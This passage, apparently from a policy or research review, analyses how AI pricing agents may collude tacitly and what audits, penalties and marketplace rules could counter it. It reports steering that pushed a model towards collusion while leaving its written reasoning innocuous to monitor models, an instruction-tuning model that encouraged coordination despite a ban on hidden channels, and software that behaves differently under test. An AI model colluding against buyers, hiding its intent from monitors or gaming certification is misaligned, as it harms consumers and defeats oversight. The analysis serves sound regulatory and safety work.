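A seller earns more without the new objective whatever its rival does. Without it, the seller earns 22.3 a round instead of 17.4 if the rival is an ordinary firm, and 15.5 instead of 11.9 if the rival has adopted the objective. Firms that answer to investors will therefore not adopt it voluntarily, but a publicly owned seller or a customer-owned cooperative might. If only one seller adopts it, that seller earns 4.9 less a round and buyers gain 12.1, partly because the ordinary rival has to cut its price too.

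One such seller could also end high prices that depend on retaliation. At a price of 1.93, its objective is worth 33.7 plus half of 32.7, or about 50. If the rival punishes it by returning to competition, its objective is worth 17.4 plus half of 83.6, or about 59. Because the punishment would raise the seller's objective, the threat cannot keep its price high. This assumes that the agent really pursues the objective and that the rival's punishment is no harsher than ordinary competition.

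Whether such an agent still serves its principal depends on who chose the weight. If the owner did, the agent is doing what its owner intends. If a vendor adds the weight without telling its clients, the agent fails its principal, even though buyers gain. If a legislature requires the weight, an agent that complies is still aligned in the sense used here, which takes the law as a limit. But someone would have to choose the weight and check that agents apply it, and an outside observer can't tell a generous seller from one with low costs.

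### Getting the objective into the model

The derivation assumes that a seller optimises whatever goal it has, but a language model may not. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (Riemer and colleagues, 2026) tested a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 with different goals in the same two-seller market. The figures are averages over 20 runs of 300 rounds, and both sellers had the same instruction in each run.

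| Instruction | Price | Profit of each seller |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 1.67 | 27.4 |
| Minimise price | 1.32 | 15.0 |
| Minimise profit | 1.28 | 1.8 |
| Maximise demand | 1.84 | 22.7 |

An agent that minimised its price would not have kept a margin of 32 cents, and one that minimised profit would have sold below cost and lost a lot of money. Agents told to maximise demand charged more than those told to maximise profit, though their prices varied widely between runs. Riemer and colleagues suspect that the agents are implicitly reluctant to do anything that hurts profit. Larger models probably follow such goals better, as GPT-5.4 did with instructions against collusion, but a firm that prompts its agent to consider buyers' interests should still check the prices the agent sets.

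The same group had more success by changing the model's internal activity. To find the decisions that had moved the market most towards collusion or competition, they restarted ten finished runs from each round and simulated what would happen next. They used the 50 strongest cases of each kind to calculate a steering vector, a pattern of activity that distinguishes collusive decisions from competitive ones. They then added or subtracted this pattern while the model was writing its reasoning and price.

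Pushing towards competition brought the average price down to 1.49 and the collusion index on profits to 0.01. No other change to the agents in these studies came as close to the competitive benchmark. The method also worked with three sellers, with prices on a different scale, and in a different family of models, though it worked less well when only some of the sellers used it. But it requires access to the model's internals, which a shop renting a closed model does not have, and it reduces the seller's profit. Pushing the opposite way along the same vector raised the index to 0.78, the strongest collusion in any of the group's experiments.

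The steering left almost no trace in the model's written reasoning. Another copy of the model, asked whether the reasoning suggested collusion, put the probability at 32 to 34 percent however strongly the researchers steered the first copy in either direction. They repeated the check with a panel of seven models, and none detected the change in behaviour. An auditor may therefore learn as little from an agent's reasoning as from its prompt.

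### Training agents to cooperate

A developer could also train agents to behave well towards one another. Researchers have tried this for years with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared world, each from its own rewards. They began with worlds in which selfish agents hurt themselves.

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained agents in two games. In Gathering, two players collect apples, which grow back after a delay. Each player can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a while. Firing earns nothing, but removing the other player leaves all the apples to the one who remains. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less when apples were plentiful.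 In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey animal, and both score if they are close by when it is caught. The wolves hunted together more when the shared reward was larger or when a partner could score from further away. The agents' goals and learning method were the same throughout, so the differences in behaviour came from the environment.

To decide whether a game is a social dilemma, Leibo and colleagues sort the players' learned strategies into cooperation and defection and compare four payoffs. R is what each player earns if both cooperate, and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns T and the other earns S. The game is a dilemma if

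R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S

The two sellers' prisoner's dilemma meets every condition in the definition of a social dilemma if charging 1.93 counts as cooperation. A training method that reliably solved social dilemmas would therefore teach the sellers to charge 1.93. The definition does not cover the buyers, because they are not players.

The danger is easy to see in a well-known training method. Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents a dislike of unequal results, an idea from behavioural economics. With two agents, the basic form is

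adjusted reward = own reward − α × (how far the other is ahead) − β × (how far the agent itself is ahead)

The β term works like guilt and the α term like envy. In one game, some players have to clean up waste for the group to prosper. In groups of five agents with guilt, two consistently did the cleaning, and the whole group did well. Guilt worked best for public goods like this, but only if enough agents had it. Envy worked better for protecting a shared resource, and a few envious agents were enough because they punished defectors immediately.

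If the two sellers have these same preferences, with β at one half, and both charge 1.93, each earns 33.7. A seller that undercuts to 1.66 earns 41.2 and leaves its rival with 20.1. After subtracting half its lead, it values this outcome at about 30.7, which is less than 33.7. With β at one half, a seller that is ahead is in effect maximising the average of the two profits, so it has no reason to undercut the monopoly price. The price of 1.93 becomes an equilibrium even in a game played once, without patience or threats. Envy makes matters worse, because the "defector" that an envious seller wants to punish is the one that cut its price.

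Caring about rivals' profit and caring about buyers' surplus sound like similar virtues, but the first pushes prices up and the second pushes them down. To train agents safely for a market, a developer would need to include the buyers in the training or teach the agents to recognise settings where other people need them to compete.

The newer tools still measure only the players' own payoffs. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer software that trains agents in social dilemmas much faster. They check each game with a Schelling diagram, which plots what a player earns by cooperating and by defecting as the number of other cooperators grows. A pricing game could pass that check because it counts only the sellers' payoffs. Trivedi and colleagues avoid this problem by defining cooperation as a whole society's process of selecting good equilibria, which can include competition between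 individuals. By that definition, sellers charging 1.47 can be part of a cooperative society. The definition is the right one for this purpose, but the trainer must still decide who belongs to the society and measure how they fare.

A vendor can teach its agents to cooperate without meaning to. Tian had a language model improve the instructions that two sellers shared, using both sellers' records. Although Tian had forbidden the model to turn the instructions into a channel for secret messages, it revised them to recommend keeping relative discounts steady and avoiding ties, and the resulting behaviour carried over to markets with different demand. A vendor that tunes one product on the pooled results of competing clients does much the same thing. It could reduce the risk by tuning each client's agent on that client's profit alone, against rivals that it does not also tune.

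### Certification before and after an agent is in use

Riemer and colleagues conclude that authorities should assume reasoning agents will collude, and require firms to show otherwise before using them. An agent would have to price competitively in simulated markets that resemble the one it will operate in. The tests would have to stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers could not train for them.

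*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* gives two reasons to distrust any test of this kind. A tester can try only a small fraction of the situations an agent will meet, and a program may behave differently under test, as Volkswagen's engine software did in emissions tests. The paper instead proposes the regret audit described earlier, which uses the prices a seller actually charged. The auditor doesn't need to know demand in advance and can estimate it if the seller varies its prices.

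Everything then depends on which alternative the auditor compares the seller's prices with. For best-in-hindsight regret, which the no-regret programs described earlier keep low, it is the best single price. Swap regret, which Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, call calibrated regret, allows a different replacement for each price. If u_t(p) is the profit that price p would have earned in round t, and p_t is the price the seller charged, the two averages over T rounds are

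best-in-hindsight regret = max over q of (1/T) × Σ [ u_t(q) − u_t(p_t) ]

swap regret = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [ u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t) ]

where q is one fixed price and σ is any rule that replaces each price with another. A fixed price is one such rule, so swap regret is never the smaller of the two. Regret "vanishes" if the average approaches zero as the rounds go on.

The weaker test can pass sellers whose prices are close to the monopoly price. Take the earlier market with one buyer, no costs and a monopoly price of 1, and suppose two sellers always charge the same price as each other and split the sale. Their shared price varies from round to round with the same probabilities as the random seller's price in that market. It is at least p in a fraction 1/(e × p) of the rounds, for every p from 1/e to 1. The average price is then 2/e, or 0.74, and each seller earns half of that, 0.37.

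No fixed price would have earned a seller more. At a fixed price q, it would have made the sale only when the common price was at least q, so it would have earned at most q × 1/(e × q), which is 1/e, or 0.37 again. Its best-in-hindsight regret is zero. But if it had charged a cent less each time, it would have won every sale and earned almost 0.74. Its swap regret is therefore about as large as its whole profit, so it fails the stronger test.

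*Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves how far each standard protects buyers when sellers have identical goods and costs.

| What the sellers' programs guarantee | Can prices stay high? |
|---|---|
| Two sellers, both with vanishing best-in-hindsight regret | Yes |
| Two sellers, only one with vanishing swap regret | Yes, in some markets |
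| Two sellers, both with vanishing swap regret | No |
| Three or more sellers, at least two with vanishing swap regret | No |

A "yes" means that some pair of programs with the guarantee can keep prices high. Typical programs may well not, and Maiti and colleagues stress that the outcome depends on how a program explores and updates. But a regulator has to consider what a rule permits as well as what usually happens. Hartline and colleagues construct a market in which one seller leads a common type of learning program to set high prices in a lasting share of the rounds. Both sellers earn more than they would under competition, and both pass the weaker test.

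Hartline and colleagues and *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) recommend requiring vanishing swap regret. This requirement may be stricter than necessary in some settings. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) points to a result for repeated auctions, where certain programs could not be manipulated even without vanishing swap regret.

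The audit that Hartline and colleagues propose needs the seller's prices, its sales, and the probability with which it chose each price. It has four steps:

1. Estimate what the seller would have sold at each price. If it charged 1.60 with a probability of 5 percent, each sale at 1.60 counts 20 times, to stand for the rounds in which it charged something else. For a price it never charged, the auditor assumes the most favourable sales possible, which are those at the next lower price that it did charge.
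2. For each price the seller charged, find the replacement that would have added most to its profit, and add up these gains.
3. Repeat the calculation for every plausible cost and keep the lowest total.
4. Add a margin for statistical error, and fail the seller if the result exceeds a threshold.

The second half of step 1 puts the burden of proof on the seller. A firm that always charges the same price gives the auditor no evidence about any other price, so the auditor must assume that the firm's regret could be high. The language-model agents that Bichler and colleagues gave full lists of rounds would have this problem because they mostly ended up repeating one price. Agents that give probabilities produce the record the audit needs. Asking for probabilities did not lower prices in the experiments, but it would make high prices easier to detect.

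The audit also needs a lot of data. Suppose there are ten possible prices, the seller charges each equally often, and the auditor tolerates regret of a tenth of the highest price. To guarantee the right verdict 95 percent of the time, the paper's formula requires about 20 million rounds, or 38 years of repricing every minute. This is a worst-case guarantee, and smaller samples can be informative, but the method suits busy online markets better than local shops.

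Costs remain the weakest point of the audit. In a simulation by Hartline and colleagues, two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.10 and 0.20 settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, when competition would have produced 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 if the auditor allowed for a cost of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail the audit in the first case and pass in the second, even though its program had been given its true cost. Hartline and colleagues suggest that authorities investigate what costs are reasonable in the industry, and that vendors could be required to log the costs their clients enter.

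The test can also fail sellers that do buyers no harm. Hartline and colleagues accept that it will fail a seller that optimises badly, and argue that firms have little reason to use such software. The generous seller with w = 0.5 is a harder case. If both sellers charge 1.24, either could raise its profit from 11.9 to about 13.6 by charging 1.39, so it has regret and fails a strict audit unless the auditor underestimates its costs. An authority could avoid this by counting only the profit a seller gave up by not charging less. That would still catch sellers at 1.93, and the proof by Maiti and colleagues that two sellers without swap regret must compete also relies on switches to lower prices.

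## Changing the environment: penalties, marketplace rules and information

Changing an agent does not change what its owner can earn from high prices. In the two-seller market, each firm earns about 11.5 more per round at the monopoly price than at the competitive benchmark. Penalties, marketplace rules and limits on what sellers can see all reduce that reward, and they apply to every agent, whatever its code or instructions.

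### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty deters collusion if the chance of detection (d) times the sanction (S) is at least the gain (G):

d × S ≥ G

If the authority has a 10 percent chance of catching a seller in each round, the sanction must be at least 115, or ten rounds' gain. (The average penalty in the discussion of Kaplow was slightly lower, at 10.5 a round, because a seller that undercuts also enjoys one unusually good round.)

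Authorities are slow to catch real cartels. *Optimal Cartel Pricing in the Presence of an Antitrust Authority* (Harrington, 2005) cites an estimate that a price-fixing cartel has about a 15 percent chance of indictment in any year. At that rate, collusion lasts 6.7 years on average, and the sanction has to take back 6.7 years of gains. Sellers that reprice every hour would set prices about 58,000 times in that period. The estimate is for cartels run by people, who hold meetings and leave documents. Independent agents' chance of a sanction is close to zero where the law does not forbid what they do.

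Mistakes weaken deterrence further. If the authority also punishes competing sellers with probability h, only the difference between the two chances deters:

(d − h) × S ≥ G

With d at 10 percent and h at 5 percent, the sanction has to double to about 229. Honest sellers then lose 11.5 a round on average, over half their profit. Some would leave the market, and buyers would have fewer sellers to choose from. If sellers won appeals, or sellers with ordinary margins left, those would be signs that the sanction was failing in this way.

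### Why fixed fines can leave the price unchanged

Even a large fine can have no effect on the price a surviving cartel charges. In Harrington's model, buyers notice sudden price changes more than high prices, so a cartel that fears suspicion raises its price gradually and then holds it steady. Small adjustments to the steady price barely affect the chance of detection, so a fixed fine costs the cartel the same on average at 1.70 as at 1.93. Subtracting the same amount from the profit at every price does not change which price is most profitable. If the fine averages 5 a round, for example, a seller keeps 28.7 at 1.93 and 25.4 at 1.70.

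Harrington's result is about the long run. A higher fine can slow the price rise, and a high enough fine stops the cartel from forming. If detection also depends on how high the price is, a fixed fine lowers the price somewhat.

Damages are different because they grow with the overcharge, which is the difference between the cartel's price and the competitive price, times the number of units sold. In Harrington's model, the expected cost today of one extra dollar of overcharge is

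κ = δφm ÷ (1 − δr(1 − φ))

where φ is the chance of detection in a period, m is the multiple of the overcharge that the cartel must pay, and r is the share of the evidence that survives from one period to the next. The numerator covers detection straight away, and the denominator adds the later periods in which the authority might still catch the cartel. With yearly periods, φ = 0.15, δ = 0.95, r = 0.8 and m = 1, κ is 0.40. Each extra dollar of overcharge then costs the cartel 40 cents, so it stops raising its price before it reaches the monopoly level.

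In the two-seller market, the best long-run price for the pair would be:

| Penalty | Long-run price |
|---|---|
| None, or a fixed fine too small to prevent collusion | 1.93 |
| Damages with κ = 0.40 | 1.85 |
| Damages with κ = 0.60 | 1.77 |
| Damages with κ = 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Damages with κ of about 0.89 or more | 1.47 |

American law sets the damages multiple m at 3, which would raise κ from 0.40 to about 1.21 and make collusion pointless. However, Harrington notes that out-of-court settlements for single damages are not unusual. The model is about people who plan a cartel together, but its reasoning should also apply to any agents that maximise profit after penalties.

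Sellers can end up charging more if the court calculates damages using a competitive price equal to the cost of a unit, 1.00, instead of 1.47, even though the measured overcharge is larger. The overcharge on each unit then equals the seller's margin, so damages are a share of profit and the most profitable price is still 1.93. With κ at 0.30, for instance, sellers would charge 1.93 if the benchmark were 1.00 and 1.87 if it were 1.47, because raising the price reduces the number of units on which they owe damages. At 1.93, under the lower benchmark, they keep 70 percent of 33.7, or 23.6, which is more than they would earn by competing.

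A court can close this loophole by counting the units that sellers would have sold at the competitive price, instead of the units they did sell. The long-run price would then fall to 1.82. A tougher benchmark can still help at higher values of κ by making the total penalty large enough to end collusion altogether.

### How sellers adapt to penalties

An authority that doesn't trust its estimate of the benchmark might punish only prices above some threshold. If the threshold were 1.70, sellers could charge 1.69 and keep over two-thirds of the gain from full collusion. Martini (2005) describes cartels that deliberately signal to the authority that they are colluding only moderately and will continue to do so, which lets them avoid an investigation and still earn more than they would under competition. Prices bunched just below the threshold would reveal this strategy, as would a slow rise in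 prices that costs do not explain.

The same threshold would catch honest sellers if their costs rose. If a unit cost 1.30 to make, two competing sellers would charge 1.74. The threshold therefore has to move with costs, which brings back Posner's worry that antitrust law would turn into utility regulation.

Penalties can also strengthen collusion. Harrington (2004), in *Cartel pricing dynamics in the presence of an antitrust authority*, finds that antitrust laws may make a cartel more stable, and so allow it to charge more, if sharp price cuts attract attention. A seller tempted to undercut the cartel then has to fear an investigation as well as its rivals. Bos and Harrington (2014), in *Competition Policy and Cartel Size*, find that enforcement drives small firms out of the largest stable cartels, but can enlarge the smallest ones and raise their prices. These results come from models.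 They are a reason to keep penalties but check prices after a new one takes effect.

Another difficulty is that a Q-learning program learns only from penalties it has already incurred, though a firm can read about a new penalty and replace the program. After a fine, the program lowers its estimate of the payoff from charging one price in one situation, and it may then move to a neighbouring price. It would probably learn more from small charges that recur every round and rise with the price than from a rare large fine. A firm can describe a penalty to a language-model agent in words, and the trials discussed later measure how such agents respond.

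### Showing shoppers the seller that cuts its price

A marketplace can reward price cuts without proving that anyone colluded. Amazon's "Buy Box", for example, features one seller's offer of a product that several sellers stock. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) studied two rules that reward price cuts in the two-seller market.

The simpler rule shows shoppers only the cheaper seller. Its effect depends on whether the sellers were already competing. The table gives buyers' surplus per round, with the price in brackets.

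| What shoppers see | Sellers compete | Sellers collude fully |
|---|---|---|
| Both sellers | 71.5 (1.47) | 32.7 (1.93) |
| Only the cheaper seller | 100.5 (1.00) | 29.1 (1.80) |

Competing sellers cut their prices to cost, because the more expensive one sells nothing. Buyers gain even though they lose the choice between two products. If they could see both at a price of 1.00, their surplus would be 117.6, so losing the choice reduces it by about 17. Colluding sellers lower their price only from 1.93 to 1.80, too little to make up for the lost choice. If they charge the same price, the platform picks one at random each round, and each earns half of 55.2 on average. A seller that undercuts takes the whole 55.2 once, then earns nothing in the price war that follows. Collusion is therefore sustainable when δ is above 0.5, and with δ at 0.95 the simple rule does harm.

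The second rule, which Johnson and his co-authors call dynamic price-directed prominence, protects a price-cutting seller from retaliation. The cheapest seller wins the featured place and keeps it in later rounds, as long as it doesn't raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a set margin.

With a margin of 0.30, the two sellers could no longer share the monopoly profit. Either could win the featured place with a small price cut and then charge 1.30 permanently, because its rival would have to charge less than cost to displace it. A seller alone in the featured place earns 28.3 a round at 1.30, so each seller would need at least that much to keep colluding. Together they would need 56.6, but the monopoly profit is only 55.2. This holds however patient the sellers are, so the rule also works against agents that reprice every second.

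Johnson and his co-authors then tested both rules on Q-learning programs with δ at 0.95. Without either rule, the programs charged 1.68 on average. When the platform showed every shopper only the cheaper seller, prices fell by 7 percent, but buyers' surplus also fell by about 7 percent. The dynamic rule did best when it applied to 96 percent of shoppers and the rest saw both sellers. Prices fell by about 18 percent, to roughly 1.38, and buyers' surplus rose by 25 percent. The surplus rose by as much as 50 percent with programs that could track which seller held the featured place.

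The result depended on how the programs learned. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, with the rule applied to 70 percent of shoppers, buyers gained from the dynamic rule in 68 percent of cases and from the simple rule in 13 percent. With three sellers, they gained from the dynamic rule in 98 percent of cases and from the simple rule in none. When the two products were much more alike, the simple rule also helped in most cases, because buyers then lost less by seeing only one.

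The dynamic rule was much less effective when it applied to every shopper. A seller without the featured place then sold nothing over a wide range of prices, so its program could not learn that a lower price would eventually be profitable. Margins that were too large caused a similar problem. A platform that adopts the rule should therefore let some shoppers see every offer, and explain the rule to sellers so they can program for it. In the published version, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) trace the benefit to the programs' inability to take turns and split the profits.

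A more recent experiment with people also suggests that featuring the cheapest offer is not enough. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026), participants built pricing programs on a dashboard like those Amazon sellers use. Two programs then competed for 50 rounds, and the cheaper seller made the sale in each. Participants had no costs and could choose prices from 2 to 10, any of which could be an equilibrium.

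Average prices rose in most versions when the dashboard warned about price wars, offered ready-made strategies or gave access to advice from a language model. Prices were highest when it offered a tit-for-tat strategy, which copies the rival's last move. Most of the increase came from higher starting prices and more lenient strategies. When Hillenbrand and his co-authors replaced the people with language models, reasoning models charged substantially more than people had, while models without reasoning charged low prices. A platform or regulator that wants the featured place to promote competition should therefore also look at the defaults and warnings in sellers' tools.

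### A platform that learns its own rule

Johnson and his co-authors designed their rules by hand. In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022) had the platform find a rule by trial and error. The rule sets a price threshold, and shoppers see every seller whose price is at or below it. The platform commits to a rule, two Q-learning sellers adapt to it for 50,000 rounds, and the platform scores the rule by buyers' surplus over the next 30 rounds. It repeats this process many times to improve the rule.

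Sellers in this experiment could choose among only five prices, and the lowest that covered their cost was about 1.24. In all ten runs, both sellers ended up charging that price. Buyers' surplus was about 94, close to the maximum possible with those prices and well above what either hand-made rule achieved. Buyers also kept their choice of products. The platform needed only information that any marketplace can observe, not the sellers' internal estimates.

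Such a threshold is effectively a price cap and has the same main weakness, which is that it can exclude sellers when their costs rise. When Brero and colleagues raised the sellers' costs to 1.38 or 1.67 after training, a single fixed threshold excluded every seller, and buyers' surplus fell to zero. They had more success with a threshold that depends on the prices sellers charge and was trained with random prices in 40 percent of the scoring rounds. It admitted sellers with higher costs and still reduced collusion considerably when costs were low.

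However, if a flexible threshold rises when both sellers charge more, cleverer sellers may learn to raise their prices together and pass for firms with high costs. The experiment did not test the finished rule against sellers trying to do this. A platform could detect it by checking whether the threshold gradually rises while the sellers' input costs stay flat. Signs of too strict a threshold would be empty search results and products out of stock.

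Abada and Lambin had earlier used a learning program to regulate a simulated electricity market, but according to Brero and his co-authors, it left welfare lower than collusion had.

### Does the platform want lower prices?

Brero and his co-authors assume the platform wants to maximise buyers' surplus. A real marketplace usually takes a percentage of each sale, so its income depends on sellers' revenue. In the two-seller market, revenue varies with price as follows.

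| Both sellers charge | Units sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1.24 | 98 | 121 |
| 1.47 | 94 | 139 |
| 1.73 | 86 | 148 |
| 1.93 | 73 | 140 |

A platform paid a percentage of sales earns the most when prices are about 1.73. It would prefer sellers to charge less than the full monopoly price, but it has no reason to push prices down to the competitive benchmark. If it used Brero's method to train a rule that maximised its own commission, the rule would probably hold prices near 1.73. A platform paid a fixed fee per sale earns more at each lower price in the table, because more people buy.

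Lower prices may also attract shoppers. If prices fell from 1.73 to 1.47 and both sellers stayed visible, buyers' surplus per round would rise by nearly half, and a platform that takes a percentage of sales would need about 6.5 percent more shoppers to earn as much as before. That increase in shoppers seems achievable for a marketplace with rivals. Persuading a platform to adopt the dynamic rule would be harder, because that rule also hides products. Johnson and his co-authors calculate that, when it applies to 70 percent of shoppers, each 1 percent gain in buyers' surplus would have to bring in 2 percent more shoppers to keep revenue constant. If the platform charged per sale, 0.27 percent would be enough.

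Bar-Isaac and Shelegia show in *Monetizing Steering* that a monopoly marketplace can feature the cheapest offer and still keep prices high through its fees. At a 40 percent commission, for example, a seller whose product costs 1.00 has to charge 1.67 to break even. Sellers may compete fiercely, and an investigator who looks only at their margins will find nothing wrong. A legislature that requires platforms to feature the cheapest offer would also need to monitor their fees.

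Sellers can respond to a strict rule by moving to another marketplace or to their own websites. The platform would then offer fewer products at lower prices, which could look like success unless someone also measured prices elsewhere. The platform might retaliate by ranking sellers lower if they charge less on other sites. Bar-Isaac and Shelegia (2025) report in *Ranking algorithms, learning, and pricing* that the use of off-platform prices in rankings is a key concern for regulators. This practice discourages sellers from offering lower prices on sites with lower fees, so a rule meant to promote competition among sellers can end up protecting the platform from rival sites.

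Ranking by price alone also encourages sellers to cut quality, which would show up as rising returns and complaints. A rule that protects the featured seller can keep out a cheaper newcomer. With a margin of 0.30, a newcomer whose costs are 0.20 lower may be unable to win the featured place. A sign of this would be a seller that keeps the place for months while others offer lower prices.

### When one seller can reprice faster

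The rules so far assume that sellers set prices equally often, but in practice they don't. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) studied online retailers, some of which have software that changes prices more often and responds automatically to rivals. They found that a firm that repriced daily charged 10 percent more than the fastest firm for the same products, and firms that repriced weekly charged about 30 percent more.

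This difference in speed can raise both firms' prices, even if neither punishes the other. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) explain how in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*. The slower firm knows that its faster rival will undercut any price it sets, so it has less to gain from a low one. It charges more than the competitive price and accepts losing some customers. The faster firm then charges slightly less than its rival, but still more than the competitive price.

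The effect is sizeable in the two-seller market. If the slower seller commits to a price and the faster one gives its best reply, the slower seller charges 1.64 and the faster one 1.55. They earn 23.7 and 29.5 a round, compared with 22.3 each at equal speeds. Buyers' surplus falls from 71.5 to about 60.8, though an authority that looked for retaliation would find none. The slower seller would gain nothing by catching up, since equal speeds would bring back ordinary competition.

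In a letter to Britain's competition authority, MacKay and Brown say the two features responsible are the frequency of price changes and the ability to commit in advance to an automated pricing rule. An obvious response to the first is to make all sellers change their prices at the same fixed times. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* notes that retailers often run their pricing software only once a day or once an hour already, so a common schedule would not be a great burden for many of them. If each seller had to submit its next price without seeing the others' new prices, the faster seller would lose its advantage.

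Making sellers reprice at equal speeds would do almost nothing about retaliation. If δ is 0.95 a year instead of 0.95 a round, the delay of 18 rounds that sellers could tolerate becomes 18 years, and no practical limit on repricing would impose a delay close to that. The measure therefore suits markets where sellers reprice at different speeds and show no sign of punishing each other.

The limit would also have disadvantages for shoppers. A hotel with empty rooms tonight could not cut its price at six in the evening, and a fall in wholesale costs would reach buyers later. A seller whose costs jumped during the day would have to sell at a loss or withdraw the product. Restricting only price increases would preserve last-minute bargains, but it would also leave the faster seller free to undercut its rivals at any moment, which is how the problem starts.

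Sellers could get round either version with coupons, delivery charges or members' discounts that change by the minute while the listed price stays fixed. A regulator should compare listed prices with what customers pay. If the rule were hurting honest sellers, products would tend to disappear from sale shortly before the next permitted price change.

### Hiding rivals' prices

In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, language-model agents set lower prices when the rival's price was hidden from them, but a firm can reverse this because it controls its own agent's inputs. A marketplace could try to get the same effect for all its sellers by showing prices only to shoppers, though nobody appears to have tested this. It would have to stop sellers from browsing as shoppers, and comparison sites would probably stop working.

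Even then, a seller can learn a lot from its own sales. If both sellers charge 1.93 and one drops to 1.66, the other's sales fall from about 36 to 22 a round. With 100 buyers, sales typically vary by about 5 a round by chance, so the other seller would notice quickly. A cut to 1.83 is harder to detect, because the other seller loses only about 5 sales a round, and it raises the undercutter's profit from 33.7 to 37.9. But the other seller could detect it fairly reliably by averaging over ten rounds, and at a δ of 0.95 such a cut is profitable only if it goes unnoticed for more than 25 rounds.

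Hiding prices works best where demand fluctuates a lot, because a seller whose sales fall can't tell whether a rival cut its price or demand dropped. It would also work better against agents that don't analyse their own sales carefully, which may be why it helped in the experiments. An authority could check whether it is working by asking a cooperating seller to make a hidden price cut. If it isn't, another seller's price would drop soon afterwards.

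Hiding prices could harm shoppers considerably. People who can't easily compare prices buy from the first seller they find, so sellers can charge them more. A new seller would also find it harder to see where existing prices are too high. Hiding prices only from sellers, and only where the platform can still compare offers for shoppers, seems better than hiding them from everyone.

Gur, Macnamara and colleagues (2019), in *Information Disclosure and Promotion Policy Design for Platforms*, point out that a platform influences prices through what it tells sellers about the value of promotion, as well as through the promotion itself. They add that sellers can gradually work out this value from their sales, so the platform has to design its disclosure and promotion policies together.

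*Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) generalises the point to all groups of AI agents. It treats what agents can see, how soon they see it, what they remember and who moves first as design choices, and proposes changing one at a time in simulation to find which produces the harm. That would be a sensible way to test price hiding before any marketplace imposed it on real shoppers.

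### Institutions for an economy of agents

All these measures work only if someone can identify the seller and apply the rule to it. A seller that can close its account and open another under a new name may never pay a penalty or lose its place in the rankings. Tomašev and colleagues, in work from Google DeepMind, therefore propose building accountability into the markets where agents trade. As *Institutional AI* describes it, each agent would have a permanent cryptographic identity, an unalterable ledger would record its activity, and contracts written in code would verify that it kept to its task. The markets would also have to make good behaviour profitable.

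Pierucci, Galisai and their co-authors build on this in the conceptual paper *Institutional AI*. Their central device, a governance graph, is a public document listing the standings an agent can have, the evidence that moves it from one to another, the sanction for each offence and how it can regain good standing. In the version they tested, one program turns market records into cases, and a second applies only the sanctions in the document and logs each decision. Neither program overrides an agent's decisions, so any improvement has to come from the agents' response to incentives.

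Computer scientists proposed "social laws" for groups of software agents in 1995, and later work distinguished rules that make an action impossible from rules that punish it afterwards. Brero's threshold is the first kind, because a seller whose price is above it cannot reach shoppers. Fines and damages are the second kind. Making an action impossible is more reliable than punishing it if the rule is right, but it gives an honest seller no chance to explain an unusual price.

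The experimental evidence so far comes from simulated markets with two sellers that choose quantities, which leaves several parts of the wider proposal untested. The simulated sellers could not leave and come back under another name, so the trial provides little evidence on whether permanent identities would work across many marketplaces. Agents that operate across several organisations have no common authority that they all trust, and privacy law can prevent those organisations from pooling their records. The paper also notes that harmful collusion is hard to tell from useful cooperation, and that agents are likely to adapt to whatever detects them.

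A public ledger could make collusion easier. A complete, unalterable record of every sale would let colluding firms see who is secretly cutting prices, which removes the obstacle to collusion that Stigler described. The authority needs these records promptly, but rivals should get them late or not at all. If prices rose soon after a marketplace introduced such a ledger, collusion would be one of the first explanations to check.

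It also matters who runs the institution. A marketplace paid by commission would be enforcing rules that can reduce its own income, and it could enforce them half-heartedly without breaking any. A convincing trial would need an operator with that conflict of interest, sellers that can return under new names, and enough time for the sellers to search the rules for gaps.

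## Changing the market: the number of sellers, entry and the mix of models

Penalties and marketplace rules leave the same sellers in place. Turner doubted that courts could lower oligopoly prices by punishing sellers and wanted to change the number of sellers instead. Garra did this in a simulated market by adding a third seller. When sellers use pricing agents, the market's structure also includes how many different models and vendors they rely on.

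### More sellers in theory

The two-seller market extends easily to more sellers because each new product adds one term to the denominator of the demand formula. Competing sellers still charge c + μ/(1 − s), and a single owner of n products would charge c + μ/(1 − ns). For four sellers, *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives a competitive benchmark of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The other values in this table come from the same formulas. Profits are per seller per round, with 100 potential buyers.

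| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Profit if all compete | Profit if all collude | Profit of one that undercuts | Smallest δ that sustains the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 22.3 | 33.7 | 41.2 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 12.0 | 25.0 | 37.4 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 8.2 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 6.2 | 16.9 | 34.3 | 0.62 |

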